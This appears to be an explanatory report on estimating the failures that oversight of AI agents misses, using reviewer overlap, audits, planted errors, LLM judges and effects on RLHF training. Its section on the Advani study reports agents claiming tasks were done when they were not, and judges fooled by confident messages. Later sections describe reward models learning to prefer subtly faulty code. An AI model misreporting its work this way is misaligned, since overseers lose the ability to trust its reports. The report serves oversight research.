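Suppose a second reviewer, just like the first, reads the coding agent's 10,000 outputs. Each catches 80% of the 325 conspicuous failures and 10% of the 400 subtle ones, and so flags 300. Both catch 64% of the conspicuous failures (208) and 1% of the subtle ones (4), so they share 212. Pólya's formula gives

300 × 300 / 212 = 425

but the true total is 725. According to the formula, the two reviewers missed 37 failures, when they actually missed 337.

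The reviewers work independently, but the same failures are easy for both to notice. A failure on one reviewer's list is probably conspicuous, so the other is likely to have caught it too. Each catches 212 of the 300 failures on the other's list, which suggests that each catches 71% of all failures, when the true share is 41%. The usual margin of error on the estimated total is only about 17 failures either way, which is too small to reveal this overestimate.

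If both readers catch a share d of all errors, and r is the correlation between their catches (0 if they are independent, 1 if they catch exactly the same errors), then

estimate / true total = d / (d + r·(1 − d))

In the coding example, r is 0.5. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured this correlation for AI systems looking for errors that researchers had inserted into astrophysics papers. It ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54 across pairs of systems. For a given correlation, the estimate is less accurate when reviewers miss more errors. At a correlation of 0.4, it is 9% too low if two reviewers each catch 80% of errors, 29% too low if they each catch half, and 62% too low if they each catch a fifth.

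The estimate can still be useful as a minimum. If the company is confident that its two reviewers find the same failures easy to notice, then the failure rate is at least about 4.25% and each reviewer catches at most about 71% of failures. That contradicts a claim that the agent fails less than 4% of the time, but not a claim of less than 5%.

The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers have different specialities. Suppose the second reviewer rarely runs the code but studies its logic closely, and catches 20% of the conspicuous failures and 60% of the subtle ones. This reviewer flags 305 failures, only 76 of which the first reviewer also flagged, so the estimate is 1,204. The estimate could also be too high when a person and an AI system review the same work. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers mostly flagged different paragraphs,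 although some of that difference may reflect different opinions about what deserves a comment.

False flags push the estimate up too, because reviewers are less likely to share them. If each of the two similar reviewers also wrongly flagged 50 outputs, with none in common, the formula would give 578. That is closer to 725, but only because the false flags raise the estimate and partly offset the error caused by the reviewers' similarity.

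The formula works if just one of the two reviewers catches every kind of failure equally often. If the second reviewer caught 40% of both kinds, they would flag 290 errors, including 120 that the first reviewer also flagged, and the estimate would be exactly 725, however uneven the first reviewer was. But people who read code rarely notice subtle errors as often as crashes.

### Estimates from three or more readers

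Suppose the company adds a third reviewer like the other two. On average, the failures would divide up as follows:

| Caught by | Conspicuous | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers | 166 | 0 | 166 |
| Exactly two | 125 | 11 | 136 |
| Exactly one | 31 | 97 | 128 |
| Nobody | 3 | 292 | 295 |

The three reviewers have found 430 failures, more than the total of 425 that the formula estimated from two reviewers. Ecologists have developed several methods that account for some animals being harder to catch than others, and software engineers have borrowed them.

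The *jackknife* starts from the average number of errors a team would lose by removing one reader, meaning the errors only that reader caught. Here that average is 128/3, or about 43. With k readers, the simplest version adds k − 1 times this average to the number of errors found, which gives 430 + 85 = 515.

*Chao's lower bound*, named after the statistician Anne Chao, compares the number of errors that exactly one reader caught (f₁) with the number that exactly two caught (f₂). If most errors are on only one list, there are probably many more on none. For k equally skilled readers, the bound is

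number found + ((k − 1)/k) × f₁² / (2·f₂)

which gives 430 + 40 = 470. *STADS* (2018), which applies ecologists' methods to software testing, uses the version for a large number of rounds, where (k − 1)/k is close to 1. It explains that the bound is close to the true total if the errors nobody caught are about as hard to notice as those caught once. In the coding example they are harder. Nearly all of the missed failures are subtle, while about a quarter of those caught once are conspicuous.

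A *log-linear model* describes the dependence between readers directly. Three readers sort the failures into eight groups according to who caught them, and the size of one group, the failures nobody caught, is unknown. The model writes the logarithm of each group's expected size as a sum of terms: a constant, one term for each reader, and one for each pair of readers who share more or fewer catches than chance would produce. These seven terms match the seven known counts. To fill in the eighth, the analyst assumes that the association between any two readers is the same whether or not the third caught the failure. The number missed is then

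(caught by all three) × (caught by A only × B only × C only) / (caught by A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

Here that is 166 × 42.7³ / 45.3³, or about 138, for a total of 568.

| Method | Estimated failures |
|---|---|
| Pólya's formula, two reviewers | 425 |
| Chao's lower bound, three reviewers | 470 |
| Jackknife, three reviewers | 515 |
| Log-linear model, three reviewers | 568 |
| True total | 725 |

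All of these improve on Pólya's formula, but even the best misses more than a fifth of the failures. Sorting the failures by type and applying Pólya's formula to each type is simpler and does better in this example. The two original reviewers' counts give 260 × 260 / 208 = 325 conspicuous failures and 40 × 40 / 4 = 400 subtle ones, which are the true numbers. In practice, the second estimate would be very unreliable because it depends on only four failures that both reviewers flagged. If they had both flagged two, the estimate would be 800, and if they had both flagged eight, it would be 200. The analyst would also have to know which kinds of failure are hard to notice, and even among subtle failures, some are harder to notice than others.

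No analysis of the overlap between reviewers can set an upper limit on the number of missed failures without a further assumption. If the agent had produced another 1,000 failures that none of the reviewers could notice, their lists would be the same.

### How well this worked for software inspections

Software engineers have tested these methods on documents whose defects they already knew. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had individually checked eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers combined the individual lists into every possible team of a given size and compared each team's estimate with the known number. The median errors for small teams were:

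| What the method allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ in skill (Pólya's formula, for two) | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ in difficulty (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

The jackknife did worst with two inspectors, even though it is meant for defects of unequal difficulty. One reason is that, with two inspectors, it adds to the number of defects found only half the number that just one of them found. Its estimate can therefore never exceed one and a half times the number found, which is far too low if the inspectors missed most of the defects.

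Briand and colleagues considered an error of more than 20% unacceptable, and concluded that no method was good enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended the jackknife. An earlier report on the same data, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), put the median error for teams of four or more at 5% to 16% for methods that allow for some errors being harder to find than others. Chao's methods were closer to the truth on average for small teams, but they were sometimes far off, and the worst estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true number.

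These figures may be too favourable. The known defects in the NASA documents were those people found later in development. If some defects were never found, the true totals were higher and the methods underestimated them by more.

Briand and colleagues tried measuring how far estimates usually fell short and scaling them up, using seven documents to correct the eighth, but this didn't work for teams of two or three. Estimates that had been severely low were still much too low, while those that had been moderately low became much too high. The correction also made the estimates more variable, and the variance of the two-inspector jackknife rose almost fourfold.

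The estimates can also be too high. Briand and colleagues mention inspections of C programs in which they consistently were, apparently because the inspectors had found nearly all of the defects. An estimate can't be lower than the number of defects already found, so when a team has found nearly all of them, any large error must be an overestimate.

Even a biased estimate can help with a yes-or-no decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated teams of two and tested whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. Chapman's version of the formula did best and beat the usual practice of never inspecting again. That practice is fairly easy to beat, since they cite a review in which inspections found only 57% of defects on average.

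### AI reviewers and planted errors

AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems, some of which were different versions or settings of the same model. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. If the systems had missed errors independently at their individual rates, all 11 would have missed the same error about 0.015 times on average, but they did so seven times.

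All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something instead of inserting a mistake. For example, he removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures from one paper, and no system flagged either omission. He spot-checked the planted errors instead of verifying each one by hand, so some of the seven might be debatable, but only a great many bad items could explain a gap that large.

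Running the same model again cannot replace a second reader. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times each, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. If two runs catch the same 71 errors, Pólya's formula gives an estimated total of 71 × 71 / 71 = 71, and the analyst would conclude that no errors were missed.

Two different configurations can be almost as bad. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 265 real code changes that had each introduced a known security flaw. From the published counts, we can apply Pólya's formula to three pairs of configurations. In two of the pairs, the same model worked once in a general coding tool and once in a specialised security tool.

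| Pair | Flaws each found | Shared | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol | 202 and 148 | 144 | 208 | 265 |
| GPT-5.6 sol, general and security tools | 148 and 126 | 117 | 159 | 265 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, general and security tools | 192 and 212 | 181 | 225 | 260 |

(Opus completed only 260 of the changes in the security tool.) For each pair, the formula implies that about two flaws were left to find, but the true numbers were 59, 108 and 37.

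Using models from different developers helps, but the estimate of missed errors can still be far too low. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reviewers looked for 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together caught 85 of the errors. Both models caught about 35 of these. From those numbers, Pólya's formula gives a total of at most 103, however many each model caught. The estimate of missed errors would therefore be 18 or fewer, when the two models had missed 65.

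Adding more models doesn't remove the problem either. In the study by Yang and colleagues, eight models all missed the same 23 flaws, although fewer than one such miss would be expected if their errors were independent. More than half of these flaws were logical errors. The researchers warn that strict or mistaken grading could explain some of the excess.

The overlap can be more informative for certain kinds of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, one pair of systems had a correlation of 0.27 overall but about 0.04 for errors in citations and numbers, so Pólya's formula would be nearly unbiased for those categories. But the researchers could measure these correlations only because they had planted the errors themselves.

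### What an oversight log would need

These methods don't work on most flag logs, because only one person sees each output. A chatbot's answer goes to one user, and a developer usually supervises a coding agent alone. To use overlap, a company needs several people, preferably four or more, to read the same outputs. A random sample of outputs would be enough to estimate the share of failures each reader catches, but the log would have to record which outputs each person read.

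Readers must also finish reviewing before they see each other's flags. If a reader looks at a colleague's flags and agrees with them, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. If readers instead skip outputs that a colleague has already flagged, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises, possibly by a lot. The same happens if a developer fixes an error before everyone has had a chance to find it.

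Flags have to describe the errors, because two flags on the same output may refer to different ones. In 68% of the cases where the agents tested by Yang and colleagues missed a flaw, they had reported a different problem in one of the relevant files. An analyst who treated two flags on the same file as the same error would overstate the overlap. People can also describe one defect in different ways, which would lead an analyst to understate the overlap, so two researchers merged the NASA inspectors' lists by hand before anyone compared them.

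Hiding the flags may no longer be enough to keep readers independent, because they may all consult similar AI models. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same scientific paper now share more of their criticisms than they used to. The overlap rose even between reviews that a detector didn't identify as AI-written, though some of those reviewers may have used AI without leaving traces in the text. If two developers ask the same model to check an agent's code, their flags will overlap partly because the model gave them the same answers. The log should therefore record which tools each reader used.

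## Auditing unflagged outputs and planting known errors

Comparing reviewers can't reveal the failures that all of them miss. A company can find some of those failures by thoroughly examining a random sample of unflagged outputs. Such an *audit* measures the failure rate among unflagged outputs, a rate that a flag log doesn't provide.

### A random audit

Suppose the company audits a random sample of 500 of the coding agent's 9,700 unflagged outputs and finds 22 failures. That rate of 4.4% implies about 427 missed failures among the 9,700. Adding the 300 flagged failures gives an estimated total of 727, close to the example's true total of 725. The estimated failure rate is then 7.3% of all outputs, and the estimated detection rate is 41% (300/727).

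If a share r of the n audited outputs fail, the standard error of that share is √(r(1 − r)/n). Here it is 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% margin is 1.8 points, or 174 failures either way. The failure rate is therefore between about 5.5% and 9.0%, and the detection rate between 33% and 54%. Without assumptions about the reviewers, the log alone was consistent with any failure rate from 3% to 100%.

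Many teams check only the flagged items, which measures false flags but not misses, and so can give false reassurance. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, studied 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. The model wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, so a check of the postings it labelled remote would have found few errors, but it had missed 55% of the remote jobs. The missed jobs also paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught, which is largely why a study using its labels would have understated the pay gap between remote and non-remote jobs by nearly 40%.

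Auditors also miss failures. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the coffee-ordering agent, had two people independently label the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, and most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. If the coding agent's auditors caught only 60% of the failures they reviewed, the 22 they found would imply about 711 unflagged failures instead of 427, and a failure rate of 10.1%.

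Auditors should also work without seeing information that could sway them. In Farahat's study, a reader tended to classify better-paid jobs as remote more often when the salary was visible than when it was hidden, though the evidence for this difference was inconclusive. An audit of unflagged outputs can take a similar precaution by mixing in some flagged outputs and hiding the flags, so that auditors don't assume everything they see has already passed review.

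### How many audits are enough

An audit's precision depends mainly on how many failures it finds, so the sample needed grows quickly as missed failures become rarer. To estimate the number of missed failures to within 25%, an audit has to find about 60 of them.

| Share of unflagged outputs that fail | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 4.4% | 1,300 |
| 1% | 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 61,000 |

(These figures assume that the log is much larger than the sample.)

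When failures are very rare, an audit of practical size will usually find none. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested a way to estimate failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures in most of the test cases.

An audit that finds no failures still gives an upper limit on r, the failure rate among unflagged outputs. The chance of finding no failures in n audited outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. If the company had audited 500 unflagged outputs and found no failures, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of unflagged outputs fail. That would mean at most 58 missed failures, an overall failure rate of at most 3.6% and a detection rate of at least 84%.

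The same rule gives the audit size needed to support a particular claim. To claim that the agent fails less than 4% of the time, the company needs to show that fewer than about 1% of unflagged outputs fail, which requires auditing 290 unflagged outputs without finding a failure. A single failure among the 290 would raise the upper limit for unflagged outputs to about 1.6%, which is too high to support the claim.

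The ordinary formulas for confidence intervals assume that the company fixed the sample size in advance, so it can't rely on them if it keeps auditing until the numbers look better. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on checking dataset labels, instead uses *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that remain valid however often the company looks at the results and whenever it stops. They are wider than ordinary intervals from a sample of the same size.

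### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. They usually biopsy only patients who test positive, so they learn little about the cancers the test misses. Epidemiologists call the resulting error *verification bias*, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an imaginary study of 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

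| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The Begg–Greenes correction works as follows:

1. Calculate the cancer rate among those who had a biopsy, separately for each scan result. This gives 50/75, or 66.7%, for abnormal scans and 5/40, or 12.5%, for normal ones.
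2. Apply each rate to everyone with that scan result. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans.
3. Divide the cancers with an abnormal scan by the total, which gives 67/117, or 57%.

The same calculation applies to the coding agent, where auditors checked all 300 flagged outputs and 500 of the 9,700 unflagged ones. Someone who skipped the correction would divide the 300 flagged failures by the 322 known ones and conclude that reviewers catch 93% of failures.

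The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, whether someone had a biopsy was unrelated to whether they had cancer. This missing-at-random assumption is doubtful if doctors chose the 40 people with normal scans for biopsy because of their symptoms. A random audit makes the assumption true by design. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) also recommends verifying a random share of people who test negative.

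In a prostate cancer study, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, which he got because a computer program had spotted a lesion on his scan. The Begg–Greenes method assumes that the other 220 men are like him, so it counts either all of them as having cancer or none, depending on his result.

Even with a valid sample, the corrected figure is unstable when it depends on only a few missed cases. In the imaginary study, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 people with normal scans would raise the corrected detection rate from 57% to 77%. Finding one would raise it to 87%, and finding none to 100%. A real study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected rate of 100% because it had found no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%.

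They also ran a simulation with 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a person with the disease gets a higher test score than a person without it. The true AUC was 0.75. When about 10% of people had their disease status verified, mostly those with high scores, the corrected estimates were right on average, but the middle 95% ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

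Verifying 60% of people narrowed the range to 0.71 to 0.79, but it widened again to 0.55 to 0.82 when Cronin and Vickers chose almost all of that 60% from people with high scores. The number of missed cases that the checks find therefore matters more than the total number of checks. A company that audits thousands of flagged outputs and a few dozen unflagged ones would have the same problem.

### Auditing suspicious outputs more often

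An audit finds more failures if it favours outputs that look suspicious. The estimated failure rate is still unbiased as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the analyst weights each audited output by one divided by that chance.

Suppose an automated score picks out 1,000 of the coding agent's 9,700 unflagged outputs as suspicious, and the company audits 100 of these and 400 of the others:

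| Group | Outputs | Audited | Failures found | Each one represents | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1,000 | 100 | 34 | 10 | 340 |
| Other | 8,700 | 400 | 4 | 21.75 | 87 |

The estimate is again 427 missed failures, but the 95% interval for the overall failure rate is now 6.0% to 8.5%. A plain random audit would need about 950 outputs to give an interval this narrow. Extrapolating from the 38 failures in 500 audits without the weights would greatly overestimate the number of missed failures, at 737.

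Pinterest uses this method to measure how much content on its site breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that, besides ordinary under-reporting, some people were looking for the violating content and so don't report it. They found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the share of views that went to violating content. Their system samples items with probability proportional to their views times a risk score, and a language model labels the sample. For three types of violation, the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

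The score doesn't have to be accurate. When Dobi and colleagues made it much less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed unbiased but the confidence interval became 63% wider. Relying on the score too heavily widened the interval more. They raised the score to a power when sampling, and higher powers favoured suspicious items more strongly. A power of 1 made the interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score did. A power of 4 made it 2.9 times as wide as a power of 1 did, even though a fifth of the sampled items were then violations.

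The coding example shows why. If the company audited only 20 of the 8,700 less suspicious outputs, each would represent 435 outputs. The estimated number of failures would then rise by 435 if the audit found one failure instead of none.

How an audit divides its sample between groups can matter even without a risk score. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on benchmark questions using answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, sampling equally from each confidence level gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. Sampling in proportion to each level's size cut this to 2.5 points, because most answers fell into a few levels.

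Weighting also magnifies labelling errors. If auditors wrongly judge 1% of sound outputs to be failures, this adds about 7 failures to the estimate for the suspicious group but 86 to the estimate for the other group. At Pinterest, where violations are rare, labelling error is the main concern. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of the measured violations are false.

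An analyst can subtract such errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula, but Dobi and colleagues warn that error rates may be related to the sampling weights, for example because riskier content is harder to judge. Suppose the coding agent's auditors catch every real failure but wrongly mark as failures 5% of sound outputs in the suspicious group and 1% in the other. The weighted estimate of the failure rate among unflagged outputs would be 5.6%. If the company had tested its auditors only on suspicious outputs, it would correct for a false-flag rate of 5% and conclude that reviewers missed 62 failures instead of 425. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by having people recheck a random part of the same sample and applying the same weights to the error rates.

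### Planted errors

A company can also measure the detection rate directly by planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch. The main advantage is that 100 planted errors measure the detection rate with the same precision whether real failures are common or rare, while an audit needs 61,000 outputs to measure missed failures that occur once in a thousand.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers. They made three copies of each of five papers that team members had co-written, and planted six mistakes in each copy. The system caught 60% of the 90 mistakes. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

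The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 real papers. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of its flags and confirmed 83%. Assuming the system catches 60% of natural mistakes, as it did with planted ones, there are 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60, or about 6.5, mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough, partly because the checked flags all came from papers with at least one potentially serious mistake. If the system caught only 40% of natural mistakes, the estimate would be nearly 10 per paper.

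Planted errors can be easier to notice than natural ones because they often contradict the material around them. If someone changes a number in a paper's abstract, the correct number still appears in the results. An author who miscalculated the number would probably have repeated it everywhere. Reviewers may also become more alert if the planted errors make failures seem common. In the image-labelling experiment, more frequent cancer cells in the feedback had this effect.

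Planted errors can be harder to notice than real ones if the people who plant them avoid crude errors. Real failures include programs that crash immediately, but few researchers would plant one. Deliberate omissions, like those in Litvak's experiment, can be especially hard to find.

The measured rate therefore depends on which errors someone chose to plant. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, a third at each of three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might be a figure in the abstract whose second decimal no longer matches the text, while a blatant one might be a set of percentages that add up to more than 100%. Detection generally rose with severity. The three strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while two small specialised models caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. The overall averages would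 be different for a more natural mix of severities, and the researchers warn that the planted errors may not match those that occur naturally.

The results also varied with the type of error and the reviewer's instructions. With detailed instructions, the coding agent Claude Code caught 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 27% of the citation errors. With a one-sentence prompt, its overall detection rate fell from 61% to 29%. A company should therefore test the reviewers, tools and instructions it actually uses.

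The mix matters less if the company calculates a separate detection rate for each type of error, but each rate is then based on fewer planted errors. If the coding agent's reviewers caught 10 of 100 planted subtle errors, their true detection rate could be from about 5.5% to 17.4%, so the 40 subtle failures they flagged could be out of a total of 230 to 727. Planting several hundred more subtle errors would narrow this range, but each one has to be realistic, and somebody has to remove it before it does harm.

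An audit can test whether the planted errors were realistic. If reviewers caught 70% of the planted errors but an audit implied that they caught only 41% of real errors, the planted errors were probably too easy to notice.

### AI judges as auditors

Thorough human audits are expensive, so many companies ask a language model to judge the outputs instead. The model can read all of them, but it may miss the same failures as the human reviewers.

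The automated check that Zhang and colleagues studied missed all 23 defects in one batch of conversations and seven of nine recurring problems in another. In a set of 220 conversations, however, the language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Most of the notes described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation, but the scoring form had only three categories: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice, and personalisation. The model filed 113 of 114 such notes under tone of voice, and the scores did not affect the final verdict.

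Zhang and colleagues argue that a failure rate of zero from an automated check gives no information about the true rate. If 100 careful random audits find no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3%, because careful auditors would have noticed most failures. The same result from an automated check shows only that p·d, the failure rate times the detection rate, is probably below 3%. If d could be close to zero, p could be anything. Catching 0 of 23 failures at the coffee service is compatible with any detection rate from zero to 13%. Unless people examine some of the same conversations, a company can't tell whether its check reports no failures because there are none or because it can't record them.

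An agent's claims about its own work can also mislead judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the agent had completed the task. In 36% of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed success, for example by telling a customer it had issued a refund when it hadn't. Advani tested whether five language models, given several prompts, could tell these false successes from real ones. The best combination of model and prompt ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even a full description of what the agent was supposed to do didn't help. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

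A simple statistical classifier, trained on the wording of past conversations, reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani also reports that if each method could send 10% of conversations to a person, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison seems to understate the judge's relative performance. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test cases were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At that higher rate, even a perfect judge could find only about 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of the cases. The 64% and 83% figures don't have this problem, so the classifier still appears better, though by less than the gap between 72% and 13%.

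The classifier needs examples with known outcomes. Its accuracy dropped to 66–70% when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models, so newer judges might do better. When a database records whether the refund went through, though, checking the database is more reliable than asking any model to read the conversation.

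### Combining machine verdicts with a human audit

An imperfect LLM judge can still make a human audit more precise. The judge evaluates every output, people audit a random sample, and the analyst uses the sample to correct for the judge's errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this.

One way is to measure the judge's error rates and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula. *Prediction-powered inference* takes a different approach. It calculates how much the judge's failure rate differs from the human one in the audited sample and subtracts that difference from the judge's rate for all outputs. A tuned version lets the analyst decide how much to rely on the judge:

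estimate = audited failure rate + λ × (judge's rate for all outputs − judge's rate for the audited outputs)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 the judge has no effect. Because people audit a random sample, the judge's two rates are equal on average, so the term in brackets adds no bias however inaccurate the judge is. The term corrects for chance variation in the sample. For example, it lowers the estimate if the sample contains unusually many outputs that the judge labels as failures.

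Suppose a weak judge checks the coding agent's 9,700 unflagged outputs, catching 60% of the failures and wrongly marking 4% of the sound outputs as failures. It would mark 626 outputs as failures, or 6.45%. People audit 500 of the outputs and find 22 failures, or 4.4%, while the judge marks 32 of the same 500 as failures, or 6.4%. Ordinary prediction-powered inference gives 4.4% + 6.45% − 6.4%, or 4.45%, which is close to the true 4.38%.

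The methods differ more in precision. The table shows approximate 95% margins for the failure rate among unflagged outputs, in percentage points. The strong judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly marks 0.5% of sound outputs as failures.

| Method, with 500 human audits | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human audits alone | ±1.8 | ±1.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | ±3.4 | ±0.9 |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 | ±0.8 |
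| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±1.6 | ±0.8 |

With the weak judge, both the Rogan–Gladen formula and ordinary prediction-powered inference are less precise than ignoring the judge. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with λ at about 0.4, makes the 500 audits as precise as about 640 audits without the judge. With the strong judge, they are as precise as about 2,400.

Choi and colleagues found that judges are often too weak for the Rogan–Gladen formula. They had eight models judge one another's answers to difficult test questions, which gave 56 pairs. Even under favourable assumptions, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed for a given precision in only 6 pairs. On a second test, with questions that included images, it did so in none. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would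 have taken four times as many human labels as not using a judge. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

This is a stronger argument against the Rogan–Gladen formula than against using judges. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than the formula in large samples, and that for yes-or-no outcomes the tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. In large samples, the tuned version can't be less precise than human audits alone, because the analyst can set λ to 0.

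A company can use the same estimate to test whether its system's failure rate is below a chosen limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that assumes the rate is at or above the limit and rejects that assumption only if the combined evidence is strong enough, so the burden of proof is on the company that wants to call its system safe.

In a small audit, the best value of λ is uncertain because the analyst has to estimate it from the few failures that people found. If they found none, the formula would set λ to 0 and give a failure rate of zero with no margin of error. The company should then use the limit of 3/n from the human audits, however many outputs the judge has read.

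## Training on flagged errors: consequences for RLHF

Many companies use people's flags, ratings or comparisons to train an AI model as well as to measure it, so the errors people miss affect what the model learns. When people next flag errors, they are reviewing a model that training has already adapted to its reviewers.

### From human judgments to a trained model

The best-known way to train on such reactions is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe its three stages:

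1. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers.
2. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score.
3. The developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of the first stage.

The second stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which links scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

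1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%.

Missed failures make these reward gaps too small. Suppose raters compare a sound program with a faulty one, choose the sound one if they notice the fault, and otherwise choose at random. If they notice a conspicuous fault 80% of the time, they choose the sound program 90% of the time, which gives a gap of 2.2. If they notice a subtle fault 10% of the time, they choose the sound program 55% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.2. The reward model therefore penalises the conspicuous fault 11 times as heavily as the subtle one, even if both do equal harm.

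The gap can also have the wrong sign. If the program with the subtle fault looks a little tidier, and raters who miss the fault prefer it 60% of the time, raters overall choose the sound program in only 46% of comparisons. Training then favours the faulty program, and collecting more comparisons would make the 46% estimate more precise without correcting the preference.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce choices near 50–50, and the usual method treats both as small differences in quality. Xing proves that comparisons alone, however many, can't separate the effects of quality, attention and raters' default habits.

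Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In an example from Xing, answer A is best, B is second and C is worst. With one choice of numbers, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because that difference is easy to see. B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the reward model scores B higher.

Xing also found circular patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models. No single set of scores can reproduce these patterns. Uneven attention would explain them, but so might differences in taste between voters.

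### Treating silence as approval

A rater who compares two answers is at least asked to look at both, but a cheaper pipeline might treat every unflagged output as a good example. In the coding example, reviewers flagged 300 of 10,000 outputs and missed 425 of the 725 failures, so this pipeline would label 9,700 outputs as good. Only about 4% of all labels would be wrong, but 360 of the 400 subtle failures would be labeled good.

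The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that one-sixth to one-third of preference labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal halved. A log with 4% wrong labels looks safe by that standard, but 90% of its labels for subtle failures are wrong. Wu also found that the standard accuracy measure for reward models hardly changed as corruption increased, so developers who rely on it might not notice a problem.

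Sound outputs would still have a slight advantage over subtle failures in the labels, because reviewers flag 10% of subtle failures and, in this example, no sound outputs. False flags could remove that advantage. If reviewers wrongly flagged 12% of correct but unusual-looking programs, a model trained to treat unflagged programs as correct would learn to prefer subtle failures to unusual correct solutions.

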